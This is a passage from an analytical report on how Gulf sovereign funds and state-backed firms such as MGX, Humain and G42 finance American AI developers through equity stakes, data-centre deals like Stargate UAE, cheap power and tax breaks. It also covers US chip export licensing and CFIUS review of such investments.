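| Developer and date | Size | Valuation | Gulf investors | What Gulf investors paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, January | $20bn | About $230bn, in press reports | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, Humain | Humain $3bn; others undisclosed, under $17bn |
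| Anthropic, February | $30bn | $380bn | MGX (co-lead), Qatar Investment Authority | Undisclosed, under $30bn |
| OpenAI, March | $122bn | $852bn | MGX (co-lead) | Undisclosed, under $12bn |
| Anthropic, May | $65bn | $965bn | MGX | Undisclosed, under $50bn |
| Anthropic, November listing | $93.5bn, plus $26bn sold privately | About $1.5tn | MGX | Undisclosed |

The upper limits are the amounts left after subtracting what other investors are known to have paid. They are high because many other investors shared the remainder. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) names two lead investors and five co-leads in Anthropic's February round, with MGX among the co-leads. The Qatar Investment Authority joined without a leading role, as it had in Anthropic's $13 billion round of September 2025. The best-known state investor in the February round was GIC,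 a sovereign wealth fund from Singapore, which led the round with the American firm Coatue.

The title of co-lead is a poor guide to how much an investor paid. MGX co-led OpenAI's round at a valuation of $852 billion (Your AI Reference, 2026). Even if it had provided all of the roughly $12 billion that did not come from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, that money would have bought only 1.4 per cent of OpenAI. MGX already owned some of the company, and Varghese counts this as its fifth follow-on investment there. In May it took a smaller part in Anthropic's fundraising. Windows Report's *Anthropic Hits $965 Billion Valuation* lists it among the other major investors, below four leads and a group of co-leads.

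Humain is unusual in having published the size of its investment. It announced in February 2026 that it had put $3 billion into xAI's funding round, which would have bought about 1.3 per cent of xAI at the reported valuation. SpaceX took over xAI the same month, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, and xAI's shareholders received SpaceX shares in exchange for theirs. Humain's stake became about a quarter of 1 per cent of a company that also builds rockets and satellites. The Qatari fund and MGX, which had both backed xAI since at least 2024, also received SpaceX shares for their stakes. All three investors' money went to xAI before the merger, so it counts as AI funding, but any money they put into SpaceX now could also pay for rockets.

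In Anthropic's listing, seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought the $26 billion in shares sold privately. No Gulf fund took part in that sale, but Bloomberg, cited by Varghese, reported that MGX bought shares in the public part of the offering.

### What a stake is worth after later rounds

These figures are easy to misread without the arithmetic of a funding round. A post-money valuation is the value of the whole company at the round's share price, with the new money included. Anthropic's $380 billion in February was post-money, so investors valued the existing company at $350 billion and added $30 billion. An investor's share of the company is the amount invested divided by the post-money valuation:

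$1 billion ÷ $380 billion = 0.26 per cent

In May, Anthropic sold another $65 billion of shares at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. An investor who bought none of them now owned a smaller fraction, because the company had more shares. The existing shareholders together kept 900/965 of it, or about 93 per cent, and the 0.26 per cent stake shrank to just under 0.25 per cent. Each share had become much more valuable, though:

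$1 billion × ($965 billion − $65 billion) ÷ $380 billion = $2.4 billion

The investor's money had more than doubled in about three months, though its share of the company had shrunk slightly, which investors call dilution. The same method can be used to estimate the stake's value at the November listing. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion at that price. About $105 billion of this was new money, before the banks used their option, which leaves about $1.4 trillion for the older shares. The February investor's stake would have been worth $3.4 billion at the offer price and about $4 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. These estimates ignore any shares Anthropic issued to staff and others between the rounds, which would lower the figures somewhat.

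An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that, at that closing price, the Anthropic shares the fund still held were worth about $20 billion more than it had paid for them. The table shows how much MGX would have had to invest to make that gain if it had bought all of its shares at one time.

| Time of purchase | Value of $1bn on 19 November 2026 | Investment needed for a $20bn gain |
|---|---|---|
| FTX sale, 2024 | About $28bn | About $0.7bn |
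| February 2026 | About $4bn | About $7bn |
| May 2026 | About $1.7bn | About $29bn |
| November 2026 offering | $1.17bn | $117bn |

The last figure is larger than the whole offering, so most of MGX's gain must come from earlier purchases. Varghese reports that MGX already had a stake before the February round. The spokesperson also said that buying in several rounds had kept the fund's average entry valuation attractive, which suggests the same thing.

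The $20 billion gain also limits how much MGX could have paid in February. Every $1 billion it invested then had gained about $3 billion by 19 November. The shares it bought in other rounds had also gained, because none of these rounds priced Anthropic's shares above that day's close. So MGX probably put no more than about $7 billion into the February round, far below the $30 billion limit set by the round's size alone. If MGX now controls the shares that ATIC Third International bought from FTX, the figure is much lower, since those shares alone could account for most of the gain.

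MGX's stake must be worth more than its $20 billion gain, since its value is the gain plus the cost. That is at least 1.1 per cent of Anthropic, which was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close. This fits with 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), which ranks MGX among Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic shareholders. Gulf News reports that the shares fell 9 per cent on their second day of trading, which would have cut the value of MGX's stake by at least $1.8 billion.

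Anthropic received what MGX paid for new shares, which could be a few billion dollars. The $20 billion gain came from other investors' willingness to pay more for the same shares later, so none of it is research funding. The gain is better evidence of what Abu Dhabi got out of the relationship than of how much it supported Anthropic.

### Whose money does MGX invest?

"State money" is too simple a description of MGX's $49 billion fund. Investors in this kind of fund commit to pay up to a set amount, and the manager asks for the cash when it finds something to buy. The investors share the profits but do not normally choose the companies. MGX had aimed to raise $45 billion, and it had already invested in 14 companies through the fund by the time it finished raising the money.

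*Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026) adds private investors to Dina's list of sovereign funds, pension funds and other institutions. MGX has not published how much each group committed, so governments could have provided most of the money or only a small part of it. Some of the government money may come from Abu Dhabi's neighbours. It is also unclear how many of MGX's AI shares belong to this fund, because MGX was buying into OpenAI and xAI in 2024, long before the fund closed.

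The profits are split too. Suppose MGX invests $1 billion from a fund in which Abu Dhabi provided 40 per cent of the money and outsiders 60 per cent, and the investment grows to $2.4 billion, as in the Anthropic example. The outsiders' share of the $1.4 billion gain is $840 million. Managers of private funds commonly keep a fifth of their clients' profits, which would be $168 million here. If Abu Dhabi owned all of the manager, it would receive that fee plus its own $560 million share, or $728 million in total. It would get about half of the profit after providing two-fifths of the money. MGX's actual terms are private and may be quite different.

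MGX chooses which developers to fund, but some of the money comes from outside investors, so "state-directed money" describes this fund more accurately than "state money". These investors may even increase Abu Dhabi's influence by letting it direct more capital than it could commit alone.

### How the Iran war affected the funds

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded by attacking the Gulf states and shipping. Tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, largely stopped, and oil rose above $100 a barrel in March. Oil exporters earned more for each barrel, but fewer barrels reached customers.

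The state in the earlier example exports 3 million barrels a day and clears $180 million on them at $70 a barrel. At $100 a barrel, it clears $90 on each one after production costs, so it can lose a third of its exports and still make the same amount. If it loses half, it clears $135 million a day, or about $49 billion a year. Its government spends $46 billion, which would leave about $3 billion for the sovereign fund instead of $20 billion. In a war, the government would also have to pay for air defence and repairs, which could easily use up that $3 billion.

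Which states were closest to that position depended on geography. Saudi Arabia can send several million barrels a day through a pipeline to the Red Sea, and the UAE can send roughly half of its exports through a pipeline to Fujairah, outside the strait. Kuwait and Qatar have no such route. Qatar also stopped producing liquefied natural gas, its main export, in early March after Iranian attacks on its plants. The Financial Times reported that month that some Gulf governments were reviewing their existing and planned investment commitments.

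The deals that followed show little sign of a general retreat. xAI's January round and Anthropic's February round came before the war, but OpenAI closed its round, co-led by MGX, at the end of March. MGX invested in Anthropic in May and again in November, and it closed its own fund mid-year with $4 billion more than it had sought. The Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti funds were reportedly preparing to buy SpaceX shares in June.

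It is harder to tell whether Qatar's fund invested in Anthropic's May round. The fund is listed among the investors in the xAI and Anthropic rounds before the war, but Windows Report does not name it among those in the May round. That list leaves out several institutions, so the fund may have invested without being named. It may equally have decided the price was too high, after Anthropic's valuation had more than doubled in three months.

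A war would affect these investments slowly, because a sovereign fund with hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for a $1 billion stake by selling other assets or borrowing, even in a year with no oil revenue. Investors often agree to large deals months before they pay, and withdrawing would damage their reputation with companies they may want to back again. MGX also has outside investors, whose commitments do not depend on oil prices or on shipping through the strait. Even so, the Gulf funds might have invested more without the war. A long period of low exports would matter more than a short one, because governments would eventually draw on the funds to pay salaries, leaving less for AI companies.

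## How much do data-centre deals, cheap power, subsidies and tax breaks save?

An AI developer can get Gulf support without selling shares, by renting computers in a data centre that a state-backed company has paid for. The government provides land and a grid connection. A state-owned or state-backed company constructs the buildings with its own money and bank loans, and it or a cloud computing firm buys the chips. The developer signs a contract for several years and usually starts paying when the computers are ready.

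The rent for a hosted data centre normally has to cover the host's spending plus a profit over the life of the contract, so the arrangement is more like a loan than a gift. It saves the developer money only if the host charges less than other landlords, perhaps because it borrows cheaply, has cheap electricity or accepts a low return.

Even at an ordinary rent, an AI developer gains from paying later. If OpenAI bought a $38 billion data centre by selling new shares at its November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would give up about 3 per cent of the company. Renting avoids that sale, and the host takes on some of the risk that demand for AI is lower than expected.

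Developers rent from American landlords in the same way. The Gulf landlord is unusual because the people who direct it also govern the country. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42, which hosts OpenAI, and MGX, which owns shares in OpenAI.

### Stargate UAE

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes two investments that the partners agreed in May 2025. One is a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due to start in 2026. The cluster is part of a 5-gigawatt campus that the American and Emirati presidents had unveiled a week before the agreement. The other investment is UAE money for OpenAI's data centres in the United States.

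According to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025), G42 pays for the buildings. Its subsidiary Khazna Data Centers constructs them. OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle will operate the site. Nvidia supplies the computers, and Cisco supplies the networking and security equipment. Gulf Business' *Stargate UAE* describes the Japanese investor SoftBank only as a "strategic partner".

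The partners have been less clear about who buys the chips, which are the largest cost. The research group Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images and company documents. Its *OpenAI Stargate UAE* concludes that G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. If so, Abu Dhabi is financing nearly the whole project, and OpenAI has to raise very little money before the data centre opens.

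EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* notes that G42's announcement gives no cost for Stargate UAE. Epoch AI estimates $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts and $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt, including chips. Banks provide some of the money. EnterpriseAM's *Khazna Data Centers lines up USD 2.62 bn in debt* reports a ten-year loan from two Abu Dhabi banks for Khazna's expansion at home and abroad. Even if Khazna spent the whole loan on Stargate UAE, it would cover only about a third of the first phase.

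Construction is roughly on its original schedule. The partners first promised 200 megawatts by the end of 2026. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, moved the target up to the third quarter, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). The builders missed that date. In early December 2026 Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings and was moving on to commissioning, the testing needed before customers can use a site. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that Khazna was starting to bring in workers and equipment for the next phase.

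The rest of the campus is much less certain. As of Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*, G42 had confirmed no completion dates beyond the first 200 megawatts. Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028, based partly on a November 2025 satellite image that showed no clear sign of further buildings and on how long similar sites have taken.

OpenAI's cluster would leave 4 of the campus's advertised 5 gigawatts for other tenants. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and three chip companies. The two finished buildings account for 4 per cent of the advertised capacity.

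### Humain's deals in Saudi Arabia

Humain wants 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034 (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*). Its plans with xAI are the closest Saudi equivalent to Stargate UAE. In November 2025 the two companies announced a data centre of at least 500 megawatts with Nvidia chips, which would be xAI's first large computing site outside the United States.

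Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* calls the deal a framework agreement. Such agreements set out what the companies intend to do and usually leave prices and firm commitments to later contracts. xAI may also need the site less now, because its parent, SpaceX, has enough computers in the United States to lease some to Anthropic.

Humain's other American partners have different roles, and only some of them would be tenants.

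| Partner | What the deal covers | Humain's relationship to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | At least 500 MW, with Nvidia chips | Host, and shareholder in xAI |
| Amazon Web Services | 150,000 Nvidia chips in a Riyadh "AI Zone" | Host and business partner |
| AMD | Up to 500 MW of equipment over five years | Buyer of chips |
| Qualcomm | 200 MW of equipment, starting in 2026 | Buyer of chips |

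The Amazon figure comes from Fortune (2025). *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) puts the AMD equipment at roughly $10 billion. In the AMD and Qualcomm deals, Saudi money goes to American chip makers, and no AI developer has promised to rent the resulting computing capacity.

In August 2026, Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt started work on 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, according to W.Media's *DataVolt and HUMAIN break ground on first AI data center in NEOM* (2026). In May, Humain had also invited bids for infrastructure at a separate 6-gigawatt campus in east Riyadh (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*).

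These ambitions are large compared with the country's present industry. Saudi data centres had a total capacity of 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, according to official data reported by Hancock. *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026) gives the same figure for early 2023. The later date is more plausible because the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal estimated capacity in August 2026 at 12 watts per resident, or a little over 400 megawatts for about 35 million people.

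Humain cannot rely on the Saudi state for all the money. An Alvarez & Marsal adviser told Hancock that the Public Investment Fund wants its companies to depend less on state funding. Humain is preparing to sell shares to the public and seeking outside investors for a $2.5 billion data-centre fund. Alvarez & Marsal estimate that Saudi Arabia will need up to $42 billion by 2030 to build about half of the capacity that companies have announced. Banks and bondholders would lend $32 billion of that, about three-quarters, and they will want to see that the data centres have tenants.

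Humain's investment policy helps to produce those tenants. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, plans a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion that will back only companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. "We don't do passive investments," he said. If Humain invests $1 billion in a start-up that then spends $300 million of it renting Saudi computers, that $300 million returns to the kingdom and Humain keeps all its shares. The start-up has $700 million left to spend freely, and less choice about where it works. Amodei, by contrast, wanted "purely financial" investment for Anthropic.

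### Gulf money in French and American data centres

A Gulf fund can also pay for computers in a democracy. Campus AI, a French venture between MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia, began in May 2025 as a plan for a 1.4-gigawatt site near Paris. Its planned capacity has since grown to as much as 3 gigawatts. At American construction prices, that would cost more than $130 billion, far more than Mistral could easily raise alone. Abu Dhabi's wealth makes such a plan conceivable, though MGX has not promised to pay for all of it.

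The French campus would be subject to French courts, regulators and police. MGX could influence it through whatever ownership rights the partners have agreed, but Abu Dhabi's government could not seize the chips or order the staff to hand over data. The arrangement avoids Amodei's main objection to data centres in the Gulf while giving a Western developer access to Gulf capital.

MGX is also investing in the United States, where it and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expanding the company, Varghese reports. G42's cloud business already runs smaller sites in Texas and New York, according to Patel and colleagues. Electricity is more expensive in both France and the United States than in the Gulf, so MGX's investments there suggest that developers value its capital even without cheap energy.

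### Do capital, speed or cheap energy matter most?

Saudi Arabia charges cloud computing companies 18 halalas (4.8 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to the Saudi Electricity Company's *Bills and Consumption*. Government departments pay 32 halalas and industrial users pay 20. The cabinet introduced the cloud rate in 2021 (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia reduces power tariff to boost cloud computing*, 2021). Epoch AI estimates that American data centres pay an average of about 8.3 cents. Stargate UAE's partners have not announced its electricity price, but a saving of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour is a reasonable assumption for a Gulf site.

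A gigawatt that runs all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, or 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours:

1 million kilowatts × 8,760 hours = 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours

8.76 billion × $0.03 = $263 million a year

The actual saving would probably be smaller. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre's computers use 71 per cent of their maximum power on average, and that cooling and other equipment add 14 per cent to that. On those assumptions, a site with 1 gigawatt of computers would use 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year and save $213 million.

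Epoch AI estimates that owning and running such a site in the United States costs $8.5 billion a year, including the purchase price of the chips and buildings spread over their useful lives. Saving $263 million reduces that by about 3 per cent. Even free electricity would reduce it by only about 7 per cent.

Nearly all the rest of the cost comes from capital. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical construction cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, made up of $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. An investor who pays for this wants the money back with a return. If the cost is *P*, the yearly return is *r* and the equipment lasts *n* years, an equal payment each year has to be:

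*P* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

If the hardware lasts 5 years and the rest lasts 15, then at a return of 9 per cent the hardware costs $7.7 billion a year and the rest $1.7 billion, or $9.4 billion in total. At 6 per cent the total falls to about $8.6 billion. Each percentage point off the return saves about $300 million a year, slightly more than the 3-cent saving on electricity.

| Change, for a 1-gigawatt site | Approximate saving |
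|---|---|
| Electricity 3 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper | $263m a year |
| Required return 1 percentage point lower | $300m a year |
| Required return 3 percentage points lower | $890m a year |
| Installed chips start work one month sooner | $600m, once |

The last row assumes that $30 billion of chips are already in place and waiting for power or cooling. At Epoch AI's rate for spreading hardware costs, they cost their owner $7.2 billion a year, or $600 million a month, whether or not they are used. A one-month delay therefore costs more than cheap electricity would save in two years. The developer also trains its next model later than its competitors do.

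On these numbers, speed therefore matters most, followed by capital. Cheap energy is a distant third unless the host's capital is only slightly cheaper. But the developer benefits only if a Gulf site is faster, or cheaper to finance, than the alternatives.

Abu Dhabi does not seem to build data centres faster than other places. Builders cleared the land for Stargate UAE in June 2025 and finished two buildings 18 months later. The world's largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi to take about two and a half. The Gulf can still save time for a company that cannot get a grid connection at home, since its alternative is no new data centre at all. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that American grids were reaching their limits.

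Patel and colleagues also claim that Gulf investors have a "huge advantage in cost of capital" over hyperscalers, the largest American cloud companies. This seems overstated as a claim about interest rates, because Microsoft has a higher credit rating than Abu Dhabi. More convincingly, they say that hyperscalers' finance chiefs are reluctant to approve speculative projects. Gulf rulers can take that risk, and can accept a lower return if they also want the technology in their country. Gulf investors have a larger advantage over OpenAI, which loses money, or over a small cloud start-up.

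This advantage may have shrunk since Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, which gave lenders and insurers a reason to charge more. Cheap capital for G42 also does not necessarily lower OpenAI's rent, which neither company has published. G42 may be passing on its savings or keeping them as profit.

### Subsidies and tax relief

| Scheme | Benefit | Main limit for an AI developer |
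|---|---|---|
| Saudi cloud tariff | Electricity at 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour | Electricity must exceed 20% of operating costs |
| Saudi regional headquarters programme | No corporate income or withholding tax for 30 years | Covers only headquarters work |
| UAE free zones | 0% corporate tax on qualifying income | 15% minimum for large multinationals |
| UAE research credit | 15% to 50% of eligible spending | At most 2 million dirhams ($545,000) a year |

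The Saudi electricity discount goes to the data centre's operator. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission's *Request Electrical Tariff* requires the operator to register as a cloud computing business and to show that electricity makes up more than 20 per cent of its operating costs. An AI data centre should pass this test if operating costs cover only running costs such as power, staff and repairs. If they also include the falling value of the chips, electricity's share is probably well under 20 per cent.

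The headquarters relief is generous but narrow. It covers corporate income tax and withholding tax, which a country charges on certain payments abroad (Saudi Press Agency's *30-Year Tax Relief Added to Incentives for the Saudi Program* (2023)). KPMG's *Tax rules for regional headquarters* says the headquarters' work must consist of supervising, guiding and supporting the group's businesses in the region. Income from renting out computers or selling a chatbot would not obviously qualify.

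A company may care more about qualifying for government contracts than about the tax savings from a headquarters. Saudi government bodies generally cannot hire a multinational that has no regional headquarters in the kingdom, according to Conventus Law's *Saudi Arabia's RHQ Program*. A developer that wants to sell AI services to Saudi ministries therefore has a reason to open one even if it saves no tax.

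The UAE's ordinary corporate tax rate is 9 per cent, and companies in free zones pay nothing on certain kinds of income. Since January 2025, however, a top-up tax has raised the rate to 15 per cent for multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years (UAE Ministry of Finance's *Top-up Tax*). Many governments agreed on this minimum through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The minimum also applies to free-zone companies (Farahat & Co's *UAE corporate tax for large multinationals*). If an OpenAI subsidiary earned a taxable profit of $100 million in a free zone, it could owe up to $15 million.

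The top-up tax has an exception that favours companies with a lot of equipment, such as data-centre operators, over those with only an office. A group can exclude some profit in proportion to its payroll and its tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, according to EnterpriseAM. Under the OECD's model rules, which the UAE follows closely, the asset allowance will eventually settle at 5 per cent. A company with $10 billion of qualifying assets could then exclude $500 million of profit, saving up to $75 million a year.

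The UAE's research tax credit sounds more relevant to AI laboratories than it is. The UAE Government's *Tax incentives for innovation driven businesses* (2026) advertises a credit of up to 50 per cent, "capped at AED 5 million". PwC's *UAE Research & Development Tax Credit* (2026) shows that the 5 million dirhams is the limit on spending that counts, not on the credit itself. A company gets 15 per cent of the first million, 35 per cent of the second and 50 per cent of the next three:

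150,000 + 350,000 + 1,500,000 = 2 million dirhams

To get the full amount, a company must employ an average of at least 14 research staff and get each project approved in advance. The credit of about $545,000 would pay for 1,000 rented chips for just over a week. The government calls this a first phase and may expand it. For now, the credit can help a start-up but is too small to matter to a company that spends billions on research.

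Profit taxes also matter less to companies that make no profit, such as OpenAI, although a foreign subsidiary can owe tax while its parent loses money.

None of these official descriptions mentions a frontier AI developer as a user, and companies rarely publish such details. Developers most probably benefit indirectly, through cheap electricity for their hosts. Most American states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, so Epoch AI leaves that tax out of its cost estimate. At a rate of 6 per cent, the exemption would save $1.8 billion on $30 billion of hardware. Moving to the Gulf would be worthwhile for a developer only if the tax break there were much bigger than the UAE's research credit.

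### Does the capacity serve research or regional customers?

The partners mostly present the Abu Dhabi campus as a way to serve customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes "regional compute" for the nearly half of the world's population living within 2,000 miles of the UAE. It adds that the two governments have reserved the computers for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. Gulf Business mentions fast inference, which means running finished models for users. OpenAI's announcement does not mention training models in Abu Dhabi.

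The plans in Saudi Arabia are more explicit about research. Humain and xAI intend their sites for "training, deploying, and scaling frontier AI models", according to Blackridge Research's *HUMAIN & xAI Partner to Develop Data Center in Saudi Arabia*. Humain's Qualcomm equipment, by contrast, is for inference (Covington, 2025).

Stargate UAE could physically handle either training or inference. Epoch AI estimates that its first 200 megawatts will provide as much computing power as about 253,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. That is easily enough to train a large model. Patel and colleagues, writing when the campus was new, expected it to do both.

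The argument for being close to users is weak. Light takes about 16 milliseconds to travel 2,000 miles through optical fibre, and would take roughly 55 to travel from the Gulf to the eastern United States on a direct cable. A nearby data centre would therefore save a user in Dubai slightly more than a tenth of a second per round trip. That matters for a voice conversation, but hardly matters for a written answer that takes several seconds to produce. Governments have stronger reasons to want a local site, such as keeping their citizens' data in the country.

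Computing capacity that serves customers can also support research indirectly. If OpenAI moves 100 megawatts of customer traffic to Abu Dhabi, it can use 100 megawatts elsewhere for experiments without buying more chips. It can then keep its most valuable training work in the United States and still benefit from the Gulf data centres. This works only for traffic that OpenAI already has. If Stargate UAE mainly attracts new users in the region, those users will take up the new capacity, and research will gain only from the revenue they bring.

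### Can the UAE's grid supply the campus?

The grid can probably manage the first gigawatt, but the full campus would need a lot of new supply. Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that, at full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Five gigawatts running all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours, which implies national demand of around 175 terawatt-hours. On that basis, OpenAI's gigawatt would add 5 per cent to national demand, and the two finished buildings add 1 per cent. The whole campus would use slightly more power in a year than the country's only nuclear plant, Barakah, produces.

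Abu Dhabi has set aside almost $82 billion over the next decade to expand its grid and make it cleaner (Warner, 2026, *Tested by war, Abu Dhabi charts its energy and water future*). The emirate's energy department expects electricity demand to double by 2050 and generating capacity to reach 50 gigawatts (Rahman, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion*). The department's chairman argues that solar, nuclear and gas plants can together provide reliable power for AI (Al Jarwan, 2026, *The way we consume energy is changing*). He is defending his own department's policy, but the combination is sensible because data centres run all the time and solar panels produce nothing at night.

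The campus will be hardest to supply in summer, when air conditioning pushes the country's demand to its yearly peak and the data centre's own cooling needs the most power. In winter much of the country's generating capacity is idle, so the yearly average makes the campus look easier to supply than it will be in August. Saudi Arabia faces a similar problem, and Al-Kinani reports that its data centres may require 2.5 to 5 gigawatts of additional generating capacity by 2030.

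Building gas plants would solve the supply problem, but the power would cost the state more than it costs the tenant. An efficient plant burns about 7,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas to make a kilowatt-hour. If the state sells gas to the plant for $3 per million Btu, the fuel costs 2.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it could export the same gas for $10 after transport costs, it gives up 7 cents of revenue. The 4.9-cent difference comes to about $430 million a year for each gigawatt, even though no subsidy appears in the government's budget.

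## What do the US authorities allow, and what do they ask in return?

Abu Dhabi can supply its campus with land, gas and money, but the chips come from American companies, and the US government decides which foreign buyers may have them. It can also stop foreigners from buying into American companies. A Gulf state that supports an American AI developer may therefore need US permission both to import chips and to invest. Officials have argued for years about the chips, but a Gulf fund can often buy a small stake in a developer without seeking approval.

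### When does a chip need an export licence?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licences. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, which includes the best AI chips and the servers that contain them, and it sorts countries into groups that face stricter or looser rules. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but US rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. After delivery, an owner may need a new licence to move a chip to another country or transfer it to someone else in the same country.

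From late 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country in a group that the US restricts because of concerns about missile technology. The group included the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, all US security partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse a licence, limit the number of chips or attach conditions about security and customers.

### When does CFIUS review an investment?

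CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment, can examine any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. It can also examine smaller purchases in businesses that work with critical technology or infrastructure, or that hold sensitive personal data on large numbers of people. A leading AI developer probably qualifies, if only because users tell chatbots about their health and finances.

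If a stake does not give a foreign investor control of a company, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can act only if the investor also gains a seat on the board or the right to send an observer, access to technical information that the company has not published, or a say in important decisions about its technology or data. A fund with none of these rights is a passive investor, and CFIUS generally cannot review its purchase.

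| A state-owned fund buys | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the parties file in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of an AI developer, with no special rights | Generally no | No |
| 2%, with a board seat or access to unpublished technical information | Yes, if the business is sensitive | Only if the technology would need an export licence to go to the buyer |
| 25% or more of the votes | Yes, if the business is sensitive | Yes, if the state owns at least 49% of the fund |

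The size of an investment does not by itself determine whether it is reviewed. Even $7 billion, about the most that MGX can have put into Anthropic's February 2026 round, would have bought less than 2 per cent of the company. The "purely financial" investment that Amodei described to his staff is almost exactly the kind that is exempt from review. The exemption rests on the assumption that shareholders can do little harm if they cannot learn secrets or give orders. But a fund can also have influence because a developer hopes it will invest again next year, and the exemption does not cover this because it is not a legal right.

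CFIUS has up to 90 days to review a deal, and the president then has 15 days to decide whether to block it. Even if the companies did not file, CFIUS can open a review after the deal has closed, and the president can order the buyer to sell. The law keeps filings confidential, so outsiders seldom know whether the committee looked at a particular stake.

Trump's February 2025 order to restrict Chinese-linked investors also welcomed passive investment from every country and promised investors from allied countries a faster review if they stayed independent of America's adversaries. Gulf investment in American data centres can escape review. CFIUS could examine the purchase of Aligned Data Centers because MGX and its partners took control of the company, but it usually has no power over a new data centre on empty land unless the site is near a military base or another sensitive place.

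### Chip policy from January 2025 to the licences for G42 and Humain

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that put countries into tiers. Close allies could import chips freely. The Gulf states were in the middle tier, where each country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027 by default, and approved data-centre operators could import more. According to Mondaq, the rule also added controls on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some models that their developers keep private.

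The chip industry and several allied governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. During Trump's visit to the Gulf that week, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation.

*US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. *UAE-Backed Fund Bought 49% of Trump-Linked Crypto Firm* (Crypto News Australia) puts the figure at 500,000 a year. Nvidia's GB300, the chip named in later approvals, does roughly 2.5 times the work of an H100. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of what Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts will hold, 500,000 GB300s would need about a gigawatt of capacity. At that rate, the UAE could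 equip the whole 5-gigawatt campus in five years.

The agreement did not license any exports, and Commerce was slow to trust G42. When Commerce approved the first sales under the deal in October 2025, it reportedly left G42 out and favoured a few other companies. G42 responded that it had "gold-standard" security and could safely own the chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Microsoft already had permission to ship chips to the UAE. Its president, Brad Smith, disclosed in November 2025 that Commerce had licensed it to send the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or roughly 19,000 H100s.

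Saudi Arabia signed its own AI agreement with the United States on 18 November 2025, while the crown prince was in Washington. The next day the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or their equivalent, each to G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The American Bazaar describes this as a reversal, because the US had previously opposed direct sales to state-backed AI companies in the Gulf.

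The 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 have about as much computing power as 88,000 H100s. That alone exceeded the default limit the Diffusion Rule would have set for the whole UAE, but it was only about a third of what Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts can power.

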